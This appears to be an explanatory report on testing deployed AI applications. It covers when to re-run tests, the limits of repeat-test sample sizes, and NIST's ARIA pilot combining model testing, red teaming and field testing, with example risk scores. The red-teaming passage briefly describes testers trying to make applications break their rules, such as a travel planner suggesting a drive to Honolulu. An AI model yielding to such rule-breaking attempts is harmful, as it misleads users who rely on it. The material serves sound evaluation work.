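| The model, its hidden instructions or its source of label texts | The benchmark, in the public app, and the comprehension test if replies read differently |
| The layout of the app | Comprehension test and decision experiment |
| The users, such as a new language or a younger age group | Comprehension test and decision experiment with the new users |
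| The automated grader | Pharmacists' check of a sample of its verdicts |
| What people would use instead, such as a search engine that adds AI answers | The comparison with people's usual sources |
| A report of serious harm | An attempt to reproduce the fault, then the study that covers the step where it arose |

Using a product in a new place can matter as much as changing it. Mondal and Bhardwaj cite a sepsis prediction system for hospitals that did well in internal validation. In use, it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients.

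Repeat tests can be smaller than the original, but then they detect only large changes. If 70% of 600 people chose correctly before release, a repeat with 100 people would reliably detect only a fall of about 15 points. A model supplier may change its model without telling the company, so the company should send the model the same questions every day and investigate any sudden change in the answers.

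### NIST's three kinds of test

NIST is developing a program called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) that combines three levels of testing. In the *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), model testing checks whether an application can do what its developer claims, red teaming deliberately attacks it, and field testing examines how people use it in ordinary circumstances.

Five organizations submitted seven applications for the pilot (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). The pilot included the travel planner, television guide and meal planner whose scripted results differed from those with human testers. For red teaming, NIST asked people to make the applications break their rules, for example by getting the travel planner to suggest driving from San Diego to Honolulu. Field testers received an everyday task, such as planning a meal that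 fitted their diet, and chatted with an application until they felt they had the information they needed.

*Reality Check* (2025) argues that field testing can uncover rare situations that laboratory benchmarks of single replies might miss, and can show how people adapt to a system over several sessions. Red teaming is better at finding the worst an application can do, but an attacker's success rate does not estimate how often ordinary users will meet the same failure, because they are not trying to cause it.

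NIST published example scores for three applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk. The scores for red teaming and field testing combine annotators' judgments with the testers' own ratings:

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

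NIST warns against comparing applications because each had a different task. But results for the same application also differ between levels, and the level with the highest risk is different in each row.

In all three rows, the overall score equals the highest of the three individual scores. This makes sense when the aim is to avoid missing a problem, because an average could hide one bad result behind two good ones. But it also means that one badly designed test can determine the overall score. The meal planner's 6.30 comes entirely from a script of eight prompts, some of them odd, so it is a reason to investigate, not an estimate of the risk to a typical cook.

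The testers and the annotators also disagreed. In field testing, testers' ratings gave the meal planner a risk of 2.03, while annotators who read the conversations gave it 3.56. For the television guide, the testers' figure was higher, at 5.00 compared with 3.58. Such differences can be informative, since a user may not notice a forbidden ingredient and an annotator may not know what annoyed the user.

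NIST hopes that field testing can reveal "whether, how often, and for whom" an interaction contributed to a good or bad effect. The pilot's questionnaires recorded only opinions and intentions, such as whether testers trusted the application and how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. To measure effects, NIST would have to check later what the testers had cooked and compare them with people who had planned a meal without the application.
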